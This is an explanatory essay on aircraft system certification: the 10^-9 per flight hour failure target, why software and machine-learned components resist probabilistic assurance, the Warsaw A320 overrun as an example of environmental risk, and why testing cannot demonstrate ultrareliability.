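# Limits on how reliable intelligent systems in aircraft can be made

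## What failure probability must an aircraft system meet?

Before a new type of airliner may carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify that its design complies with published safety rules. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both apply rule 25.1309 to the systems of large aeroplanes, including the brakes, cabin pressurisation and the computers that move the control surfaces. Under this rule, the more harm a failure would do, the less likely it must be. For failures that could destroy the aircraft, the accepted probability is about one in a billion per hour of flight.

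Manufacturers and researchers now want to give aircraft systems tasks that require perception and judgement, such as finding a runway in a camera image or avoiding other traffic. They build many of these systems by machine learning, in which a computer fits a program's behaviour to examples. It is uncertain whether such a system can be as reliable as the rule requires, or whether anyone could show that it was.

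Commercial jets already set a high standard to match. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites an industry figure of 0.11 for their fatality risk per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. The figure includes accidents from every cause, including weather and pilots' mistakes, whereas 25.1309 concerns only the risk from the aircraft's systems.

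### Severity classes and their probabilities

The current American wording dates from August 2024, when the FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing systems, including flight controls and engines. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published three days later, describes one accepted way to comply. The FAA states that the circular's classes and probability terms match EASA's. EASA has also been revising its guidance on 25.1309, and its *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023) lists the text on development assurance among the items to update.

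Both authorities set probabilities for failure conditions, not for individual parts such as a valve or a computer. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people to which one or more failures or errors contribute, given the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that keeps a part from working as intended, whether the part stops working or does the wrong thing. An error is a mistake by the crew, maintenance staff, or the people who specified, designed or built the system. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures, and this distinction determines how software is treated.

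A company seeking certification begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list the functions of the aircraft and each system, and work out what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong, without yet analysing how the system works inside. For example, the FAA groups the possible failures of a predictive windshear system, which warns of sudden changes of wind ahead, into false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning, even though the system may contain complicated software. The engineers then place each effect in one of five classes.

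| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted probability, in words | Average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10^-3 or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; distress and possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10^-5 or less | C |
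| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to work reliably; a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | Order of 10^-7 or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10^-9 or less | A |

The letters in the last column show how rigorously engineers must develop an item, based on the worst effect of its failure. They come from industry guidance, chiefly the standard ARP4754A. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the standard's chart, which lists severity, probability and levels A to D side by side.

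The rule states the limits in words, and the guidance gives numbers as an aid to judgement. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. "Extremely remote" allows a few occurrences over the same period. For the two strictest classes, the FAA may accept a probability within a factor of three of the limit as still "on the order of" that limit, because data on component failures are seldom precise.

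"Average probability per flight hour" is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the hours the fleet will fly. In practice, they divide the probability for a typical flight by the flight's length, so a probability of 5 × 10^-9 on a five-hour flight gives 10^-9 per hour. If a failure can occur only in one phase, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight, so an applicant cannot lower the figure by dividing by the hours of cruise.

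No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is, so the designer must ensure that a catastrophe would take at least two failures. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup can fail without anyone noticing, and inspections keep the chance that it has failed to 1 in 1,000. If the main part fails with a probability of 10^-6 per hour, the probability of both failures is 10^-3 × 10^-6, or 10^-9 per hour.

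Engineers can calculate the probability of an event that happens once in a billion hours without observing it, by measuring much more common failures and multiplying their probabilities. The product is correct only if the failures are independent, and a shared power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems or a mistake in a common design can make them happen together. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as one failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. It will also reject a calculated probability of 10^-9 if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

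### The origin of the 10^-9 target

The FAA traces the numbers to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority of the time put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of such accidents to the design of systems. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators issued common rules before EASA existed, gave the clearest statement of the reasoning in its guidance *System Design and Analysis*.

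1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had occurred about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
2. About 10 per cent of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. A new design should do no worse, so the total for all its systems should not exceed 10^-7 per hour.
3. Nobody can tell whether a design meets that total until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft together. To give each team a limit of its own, the JAA assumed about 100 potential failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and shared the total equally among them.

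The result is 10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition.

The JAA described the assumption of 100 conditions as arbitrary. The earlier Concorde standard had capped the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions at 10^-7 but set no limit for individual conditions, because designers had to prevent any single failure from being catastrophic. The British authority later found that adding up every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical, so when it adapted the standard for its general airworthiness requirements, it divided the total by 100, which gave each condition a limit of 10^-9. The FAA adopted the scheme in September 1982. The same limit appears in a summary of EASA's guidance by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm.

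The 10^-9 target is therefore one catastrophic condition's share of the total allowed for a whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over those hours, a single condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring, and a hundred such conditions would produce about nine occurrences. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic conditions at the limit instead of 100, the total would be 10^-6 per hour, ten times the allowance the JAA started from.

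Support for the target today comes more from experience than from its derivation. The FAA denies that the values are accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft have proved acceptably safe in service when engineers combined the values with fail-safe design and qualitative judgement. That record is a good reason to keep the target for systems like those already flying, but a weaker reason to expect the same values to make a system built by other means equally safe.

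### Why software has no failure rate of its own

Engineers can give hardware a failure rate because it wears out, corrodes and varies from one specimen to the next. They can run many specimens, count the failures and use the rate in a calculation. Software does not wear out, corrode or vary between copies, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Every copy contains the same defects from its first day, and a given defect produces the same failure whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. They remark that a mechanical engineer who asks for the reliability of the software in a system is not satisfied with the answer that it is either 1 or 0.

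The JAA took a similar view and excluded software from its probability methods, because nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors that might remain after design, development and test. Exhaustive testing can reveal these errors in a simple device with a few functions. For systems that perform complex functions or depend heavily on one another, the FAA considers such testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

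Regulators instead accept development assurance, which is all the planned and systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The accepted guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The work must be more rigorous when a failure could have more severe effects.

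Under DO-178C, developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it, and engineers may not use the level in a safety assessment as they would use a hardware failure rate. Published methods predict software reliability from data such as the rate at which developers find defects, but Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's judgement that these methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

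Level A thus means that the developers and their checkers looked for mistakes with the greatest rigour in the scheme, because a mistake could contribute to a catastrophe. It does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, although charts such as the one in ARP4754A print level A next to 10^-9. Both entries follow from the same severity class, but the probability limit applies to the failure condition as a whole and the letter to the item that could cause it. A calculated 10^-9 for a computer-controlled function therefore describes its hardware failures. The safety argument for the software rests on the quality of its development, as it did long before anyone proposed putting machine learning in an aircraft.

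Not all specialists accept the exclusion. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood agree that a program will always fail when the same circumstances recur, but they argue that because nobody knows when that will happen, failures look random from outside and statistical methods apply. Daniels and Tudor present this argument in order to oppose it. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, recommends statistical testing of software, but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

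In reply, Daniels and Tudor dispute the assumption in many of the models that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs. They imagine a program that counts its own runs and produces a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It would run correctly 65,535 times and then be certain to fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

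These examples show that a clean record can be badly misleading when the trial leaves out the condition that triggers the failure, but they do not show that the probability of failure is meaningless. If the computers in a fleet had started their counters at different moments, the failures would be scattered across flights, and a passenger boarding one of those flights would face a real risk from the defect. The stronger argument for DO-178C's position is the practical one it gives, that nobody has had a trustworthy way to estimate the failure probability, even if it exists.

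### Where a learned component breaks the chain

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. It is usually a neural network, a program that transforms its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The layers contain up to millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters until the outputs match the correct answers in a set of examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, railway and car companies, contrasts such components with ordinary software, where instructions determine the behaviour.

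Some learning systems keep changing while they operate. Both Delseny and colleagues and Durand and colleagues exclude these and consider only components whose training ends before the system enters service. Durand and colleagues do so because the aircraft would otherwise be running a model that no one had verified. A frozen network of the type they study always returns the same answer for the same image, so its mistakes are as repeatable as those of other software.

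The difference is in how engineers can check it. DO-178C requires each requirement to be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check the code, and the results of those tests. A reviewer can also trace these links backwards to confirm that every piece of code is justified by a requirement. For example, if a conventional program must sound a warning below a certain height, an engineer can point to the line that compares the measured height with the limit, and can test the program just above and just below that limit.

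A system might be required to detect the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. It must do so throughout its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is approved to work, which for an autonomous aircraft would cover locations, weather, times of day and types of runway. No line of the network's code refers to runways. The code multiplies and adds, and with other training data much the same code would find ships. The network's response to an image depends on its parameters, and Durand and colleagues give several reasons why these cannot take the place of traceable code. There may be millions of parameters, and different subsets affect the output for different images, so nobody can follow the effect of any one of them. Their values come from training rather than from physics or a written requirement, so an engineer who wants to justify them must trace the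 requirement to the training data. Some models also build internal descriptions of the image that people cannot interpret.

The other links are weaker too. Nobody can state in terms of pixels what counts as a runway, so the requirement cannot be written completely and examples have to fill the gap. Delseny and colleagues call this problem specifiability and list it among their seven main challenges. A reviewer can no longer confirm the absence of unwanted behaviour by reading the code, because it would look no different if the network had come to rely on the approach lights more than on the runway itself. Testing is also less conclusive. The engineer with the height warning knows where its behaviour changes and tests there. In a network, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, so success on one image does not guarantee success on another that looks almost the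 same.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-flight company Xwing, propose assessing the network without examining its internals. The applicant would keep a strict record of the model and of a separate set of test data that the developers never see, then estimate the probability of failure across the operational design domain. In their illustrative hazard table, "runway not detected" is a major condition at level C, with a limit of 10^-4 per approach. It is classed no higher than major because the network does not steer the aircraft, and conventional functions bound and monitor its output. But if each flight makes one approach, this limit is ten times looser than the FAA's 10^-5 for a major condition, and looser than the limit in the chart that the same paper reproduces.

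The proposal brings back the failure probability, which DO-178C replaces with a disciplined development process for handwritten software. When that process can no longer link each requirement to code, the safety argument has to rely much more on a measured probability of failure. Durand and colleagues report that EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient, and that it asks for further evidence, which it calls learning assurance.

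### Achieved and demonstrated reliability

A system's achieved reliability is the failure probability it actually has, whether or not anyone knows it. Its demonstrated reliability is the failure probability that the evidence justifies claiming, at a stated level of confidence. The gap between the two is a problem mainly when the probability is measured, rather than calculated by multiplying hardware failure rates.

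A system's actual failure probability can be far lower or higher than its operating record suggests. Under an annex to IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, existing software needs about 30 million hours of operation without failure to support a claim of roughly 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour at 95 per cent confidence. A component with that record might have an actual failure probability of 10^-9 per hour, which meets the target for catastrophic conditions, but its owner could demonstrate only a figure a hundred times worse. A component with an actual failure rate of 10^-7 per hour, too high for that target, has about a 5 per cent chance of achieving the same record.

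Chris Harper, then a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, wrote in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (October 2000) that it was an open question whether anyone could really claim a failure probability of 10^-9 per hour for the autonomous behaviour of an intelligent system in flight management or control. One reason he gave was that the environment can force a system into danger even after it makes a reasonable decision. He also objected that the target assumes a pilot at the controls.

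His question concerns three possible limits. The environment may impose some risk even if the system makes the best possible decisions. Learning may leave errors that no further data or training can remove. A system that is reliable enough may still be impossible to certify, because no feasible demonstration can support a claim that its failure probability is as low as 10^-9.

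## Would risk remain if the system never decided wrongly?

Harper argued that some risk would remain, because a system's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its own actions. A gust or a flooded runway can push an aircraft further from its intended state than its controls can correct. He called such outside influences disturbances. If their size has no limit, one may force the system into an unsafe state even if it chose a reasonable action at the time.

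Better decisions can remove only part of the risk. Let E be the hourly rate of catastrophes that the environment would cause even if every decision were right, and let I be the hourly rate that the system's own failures and wrong decisions add. The total is E + I, so it cannot fall below E however small designers make I. Harper illustrated this minimum with an accident from seven years earlier.

### The Warsaw overrun

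On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. Harper thought the braking system might have decided correctly but failed to stop the aircraft in time because of the environment. He wrote partly from memory, and his account differs in important ways from the official one, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

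An A320 has three ways to slow down on the runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers redirect engine thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Each device worked only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

| Device | Condition for it to work | Time after the first wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
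| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, or wheels on both sides turning at the equivalent of more than 72 knots | Fully open after 11 seconds |
| Engine reversers | Both main struts compressed | Full reverse thrust after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning at more than 80 per cent of a computed reference speed | Working after about 13 seconds |

Other crews had reported windshear on the approach, so the pilots flew faster than normal, as their manual allowed. The control tower reported a wind of 25 km/h (about 13 knots) from ahead and to the right. But a cold front was crossing the airfield, and the flight recorder shows a tailwind of 25 knots at about 2,100 feet and 18 knots at touchdown. The tailwind limit for landing was 10 knots. At 50 feet the aircraft had an airspeed of 159 knots, 29 more than the manual's figure for its weight, and the tailwind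 raised its speed over the ground to 172 knots.

The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The recorder registered the left wheels touching down 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the crew had tried the brakes and selected full reverse thrust, with no effect. Heavy rain had left several millimetres of water on the runway and three of the four main tyres had little tread, so the tyres rode up on the water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

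The wheel brakes depended on wheel rotation, so Harper was wrong to write that they did not work because the weight lay unevenly across the wheels. The uneven weight did hold back the reversers, and it met only half of the first condition for the spoilers. The Main Commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, because their own instruments displayed the tailwind and they could still have gone around (broken off the landing and climbed away). Harper instead named an air traffic control error about the wind as the principal cause, and the Commission did find that the controllers' wind data were late. The Commission also said that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the braking systems, and that the operations manual lacked information on how much extra runway a faster landing needs.

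### Was the braking logic at fault?

Harper concluded that the system was right to withhold the brakes until the weight had settled evenly. If the wheels brake unevenly, an aircraft can veer off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as dangerous as running off the end. The crew might also need to take off again.

The Main Commission noted that the crew had no way to override the conditions in an emergency. It recommended that Airbus look into an emergency control that would operate the spoilers and reversers whether or not the conditions were met. The investigators therefore saw room to improve the logic, though their recommendation doesn't imply that it was wrong.

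Clive Leyman, a visiting professor at City University, London, with earlier connections to Airbus, reconstructed the landing in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He calculated that the aircraft would have needed 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop. If the braking sequence had begun as soon as one main gear and the nose gear were down, as on Airbus's A330 and A340, it would have stopped in 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. With the original logic, it would have stopped in 2,225 metres if the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual.

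Leyman's figures support Harper on the importance of lift. When the nose wheel came down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying about 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. That left a little over 9 tonnes on the wheels, but the two main struts each needed at least 6.3 tonnes to compress. Even a landing with level wings would have delayed the braking sequence by about 4 seconds.

Leyman estimated that the logic worked at airspeeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which is a concrete example of the kind of bound Harper had in mind. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add 20 knots, leaving a margin of 3 knots in winds that might reach 30, and Leyman considered that too little. Airbus's manual allowed only 15. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus later changed the logic so that part of the lift disappears at touchdown, while the aircraft keeps enough performance to take off again.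 If so, Airbus eased the conflict on which Harper's defence rests.

His defence therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and its braking system followed the conditions its designers had chosen. But the landing exceeded the limit set by those conditions, and different conditions would have changed that limit. In certification terms, a poor choice of conditions would be an error in the requirements, even though no part had failed.

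### Harper's 10 per cent rule

Harper hoped to measure the environmental limit. His doctoral research used stability theory, in which a designer proves that a controlled machine will stay near its intended state or return to it. Such a proof covers disturbances only up to a certain size, but historical data might show how often larger ones occur. For example, if a proof covered gusts up to 40 knots and aircraft met stronger gusts once in 100 million flight hours, the estimate of E would be 10^-8 per hour.

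A gust stronger than the bound used in the proof invalidates the proof but may not destroy the aircraft. The frequency of such gusts is therefore an upper estimate of the risk from gusts, whereas Harper needed a lower limit. To establish a lower limit, an analyst would have to show that some disturbances are so severe that no available action could save the aircraft.

Harper suggested that once such a limit was known, it might not be worth reducing internal failures below about 10 per cent of it. Suppose that environmental risk sets the limit at 10^-8 per hour and internal failures add 10^-9, for a total of 1.1 × 10^-8. Making internal failures ten times rarer would reduce the total by only about 8 per cent, to 1.01 × 10^-8. Halving the environmental risk instead would reduce it by 45 per cent, to 6 × 10^-9.

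He compared the rule to ALARP, the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". But ALARP requires designers to weigh the benefit of a safety measure against its cost, while the rule sets a fixed percentage regardless of cost. The calculation is therefore useful for deciding what to work on next, but a poor basis for deciding when to stop. With an environmental floor of 10^-6 per hour, for example, the rule would let designers stop at 10^-7 for internal failures, a hundred times the target for a catastrophic condition, even if a cheap change could prevent most of them.

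A system with an environmental floor of 10^-8 could still be certified, even though that floor is ten times the 10^-9 target. The target applies only to failure conditions, to which some failure or error must contribute, so it doesn't cover an accident caused by weather alone. The derivation of the target left about 9 × 10^-7 accidents per hour for causes other than system failures, and a floor of 10^-8 is well within that allowance. The floor would conflict with the target only if regulators counted such accidents against the system. Harper thought they might have to consider doing so once systems generated their own commands.

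### What can lower the floor

The risk that would remain if the system never decided wrongly depends on where an analyst draws the system's boundary. The braking system at Warsaw had no role until touchdown, when the speed, the wind and the state of the runway were already fixed. A system that also flew the approach could have used information about the wind, because the difference between airspeed and ground speed showed a tailwind well above the limit long before touchdown. The Main Commission judged that going around was justified and feasible. The aircraft and crew together could therefore have avoided an accident that the braking system alone may have been unable to prevent.

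Better sensing has a similar effect. The crew of a business jet that landed just ahead of the Lufthansa flight had seen the front on their weather radar. The Lufthansa pilots had not noticed it on theirs, and they switched the radar off once they could see the airport.

Operators and regulators can also restrict the operational design domain. Leyman's figure of 2,225 metres for a landing within the manual's limits indicates how much this can achieve. But a restriction protects an aircraft only if someone notices, while there is still a safe alternative, that conditions have moved outside it. At Warsaw the wind swung from 160 to 270 degrees in 18 minutes, and the heavy rain began in the minute the aircraft landed. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can reach somewhere to land, whereas a car can often pull over and wait.

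The risk that remains after a system is restricted to a domain has two parts. The first is the risk while conditions stay within the domain. The second is the rate at which the aircraft unexpectedly leaves the domain, multiplied by the chance that this ends in catastrophe. If the aircraft leaves unexpectedly once in 100,000 hours and one such event in 1,000 is catastrophic, the second part is 10^-5 × 10^-3, or 10^-8 per hour. A narrower domain should lower the first part but can raise the second, because the aircraft will leave it more often.

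If the aircraft never flies, the floor on risk is zero, but the aircraft provides no service. The floor therefore has a definite value only for a particular aircraft, with given sensors and escape routes, that has to provide a given service. Once these are fixed, Harper's argument is sound. Some disturbances, such as a violent downdraught just above the runway, may arrive too late for any decision to help.

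### Rare situations and heavy tails

Even for a fixed aircraft and service, the frequencies Harper wanted may be impossible to obtain. Suppose weather records show gusts above 30 knots once in 1,000 flight hours and gusts above 40 knots once in 10,000. One analyst assumes that gusts become ten times rarer with every additional 10 knots, and concludes that gusts above 90 knots occur 10^-9 times per hour. Another assumes that they become ten times rarer each time the speed rises by a third, and estimates about 1.5 × 10^-7. Both curves fit the two recorded values exactly, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 150. The second curve has a heavy tail, which means that the frequency of extreme values falls slowly.

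Gusts can be ranked by speed, but a drone over the runway, a misleading reflection and a vehicle parked in the wrong place share no scale on which anyone could extrapolate. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, has applied the idea of a heavy tail to such surprises. Each kind may be extremely rare, but there may be so many kinds that together they account for much of the risk.

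Suppose a fleet flies 90 million hours and meets dangerous surprises at a rate of 10^-6 per hour, so it can expect about 90. If there are ten equally common kinds of surprise, each should occur about nine times. Engineers can study each kind, correct the system and remove nearly all of the risk. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, almost every surprise will be of a new kind. Even if engineers correct the system after each one, they will have dealt with fewer than 0.1 per cent of the kinds, and the next fleet will face almost the same risk as the first.

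This matters less if one remedy works for many kinds of surprise. Going around, for example, is a suitable response to many obstructions on a runway, including some that no designer has imagined, provided the system recognises that something is wrong. The argument is strongest where recognising a problem depends on having met similar cases before, as it may with a learned component.

Harper later came to a similar view of unrestricted environments. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) point out that nobody knows how many features of such an environment a system may meet. A risk calculation is valid only if it includes every hazard, and any omission leaves the system less safe than calculated. Simulation does not solve the problem, because if an event never appears in a simulator, engineers cannot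 tell whether the event is rare or the simulator is too crude to produce it.

### From measuring disturbances to surveying hazards

In 2000 Harper planned to study the statistics of disturbances after his doctorate, which he completed in 2004. His later paper with his colleague Alan Winfield, *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, developed the stability method instead. Harper and Winfield tested the method on a simulated aircraft, which settled close to straight and level flight from a range of starting attitudes. The simulation assumed that the controls responded instantly, which no real mechanism does. The method could prove that the system would reach its goals, but they had yet to derive a theorem to prove that it would keep away from hazards. Their list of further work does not include studying how often disturbances of different sizes occur.

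By then, answering Harper's original question still required a proven bound on safe behaviour and the frequency of disturbances beyond it. His later research turned to finding the hazards themselves. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, including Harper, 2014) describes a method for doing this for mobile robots and small trials of it at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. Analysts work through a list of guide words that classify features of the surroundings, and ask how the robot might interact dangerously with each feature. They include features unrelated to the robot's job, so the analysis of a robot waiter, for example, covers children, guide dogs and holes in the floor as well as customers and tables.

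Harper and Caleb-Solly use the method to support a different kind of safety argument, in which the developer claims to have reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test from British law. The developer has to show that a competent specialist could not have foreseen further hazards or found further practicable safeguards. This does not require estimating how often every disturbance occurs, but it still requires a thorough search. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that their guide words have not been formally proved complete, and that in an unrestricted environment it may be impossible to show that nothing more could have been done.

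Such a survey produces a list of hazards and safeguards, not the probability that an aircraft's safety assessment needs. Harper and Caleb-Solly also accept that a developer might do everything practicable and still be left with too much risk. In their view, engineering analysis cannot settle how much risk is too much, and legislators have to decide.

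## Can testing show a failure probability of one in a billion?

A manufacturer whose system met the 10^-9 target would still have to convince an authority that it did. The most direct evidence would come from running the system under realistic conditions and counting its failures. A short calculation shows how long the test would have to run.

### The length of a test without failures

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(-λt), which shrinks as the test gets longer. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers choose t so that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. A worse system would have an even smaller chance. For any level of confidence C, they set e^(-λt) equal to 1 − C, which gives

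t = ln(1 / (1 − C)) / λ

At 95 per cent confidence the logarithm is about 3, so showing a failure probability of 10^-9 per hour takes about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure. The table applies the formula to the limits in the FAA's guidance. Its last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time the fleet needs at 95% |
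|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 (minor) | 3,000 | 4,600 | 9 hours |
| 10^-5 (major) | 300,000 | 460,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10^-7 (hazardous) | 30 million | 46 million | 10 years |
| 10^-9 (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1,000 years |

Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist at City University, London, gives matching figures for lower targets. Littlewood calculates that 99 per cent confidence in an average of 10,000 hours between failures requires about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing (*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, 2000).

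A system can also meet the target and still be likely to fail the test. One with a failure rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour would average three failures in 3 billion hours and have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about 3.5 × 10^-11, nearly 30 times better than the target. If a system failed once and the engineers left it unchanged, they would need about 4.7 billion hours of testing in total to make the same claim.

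*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result for a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10^10 hours. At that rate, the first failure would take on average about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, 114,000 years with ten units and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten. Even after such a test, an estimate from one failure would carry a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. They used the term "ultrareliability" for any requirement below 10^-7 failures per hour.

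Flight-control software reads its sensors at least ten times a second, or 360,000 times in ten hours. To meet the requirement, the probability of a wrong response to any one set of readings must be no more than 10^-9 / 360,000, or 2.78 × 10^-15. Running extra copies shortens the test only if each copy receives different inputs, because identical copies respond to the same inputs in the same way.

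### Why correcting faults does not shorten the test

Developers normally test a program until it fails, correct the fault and test again. Engineers fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the record of these failures and extend it to predict how reliable the program will be after further corrections. If the prediction were trustworthy, they might claim a very low failure rate without observing it in tests.

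Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as the experimenters removed the first six faults. On the fitted curve, each correction made failures about four times rarer. At that rate, developers would have to remove 23 faults to get the probability below 2.78 × 10^-15. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to find. For the other five programs in the experiment, the time to find the last necessary fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testing would take this long even if a curve fitted to six points remained correct while the failure probability fell by another eleven powers of ten.

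Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Running the program almost twelve times as long had improved the estimate less than fourfold. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

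A correction can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and failures recorded before the correction give no information about it. Littlewood therefore recommends treating the corrected program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last change. The zero-failure formula then applies again, with its requirement of 3 billion hours. His advice is even more important for a learned component. A programmer who corrects a conventional program may change a few lines and can look for the other parts that depend on them, whereas retraining can change any of a network's parameters, which can alter its response to images it previously handled well.

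### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely, and engineers can test inputs much faster than they arrive in service, a short test can cover many years of use. The expected test time is the test time per input, multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the permitted probability of failure. For a permitted probability of 10^-9 over ten hours and a tenth of a second per test, they obtained the following times.

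| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubted that this would help much in practice. The designer of a flight-control system cannot make its inputs arrive less often. Systems with infrequent inputs usually do more work on each one, so a tenth of a second is optimistic. The tester must also check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

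The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain comes closer to the exception, because it has to act only when something goes wrong. The original requirement was a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and that the regulators licensed the reactor on a claim of 10^-3 after reviewing the safety case for the whole plant. Engineers later ran extensive tests with realistic demands, which supported 10^-3 with high confidence. Such tests are practical at these levels because 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands for 10^-3 and 46,000 for 10^-4.

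A neural network that looks for a runway might seem to belong in the same class, because an aircraft lands once per flight and a computer can replay recorded images or generate simulated approaches much faster than an aircraft can fly them. Durand and colleagues propose that the probability of missing a runway should be at most 10^-4 per approach. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a network meets this limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss, which an airline could plausibly record.

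If missing the runway were catastrophic, the limit would be 10^-9 and the test would need 3 billion approaches. A thousand computers, each taking one second per approach, could process them in 35 days, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft making 1.5 million landings a year would need 2,000 years to record them. A camera taking ten images a second produces 1,800 in a three-minute approach, but these can't be counted as separate tests because they show the same runway in the same weather and light. If the network fails on one image, it will probably fail on its neighbours, so the whole approach counts for little more than a single trial.

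Simulation can supply the missing approaches, but only if it produces difficult scenes about as often as they occur in service. Suppose one real approach in a million has a kind of glare that the simulator leaves out, and the network always misses the runway in that glare. The network's true failure probability is then at least 10^-6, a thousand times the limit, and no number of simulated approaches would reveal it. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that the aircraft industry had long been able to simulate operation accurately for flight-critical electronics. But those systems mostly receive a limited set of measurements, such as airspeed and attitude, whereas a camera records everything in view.

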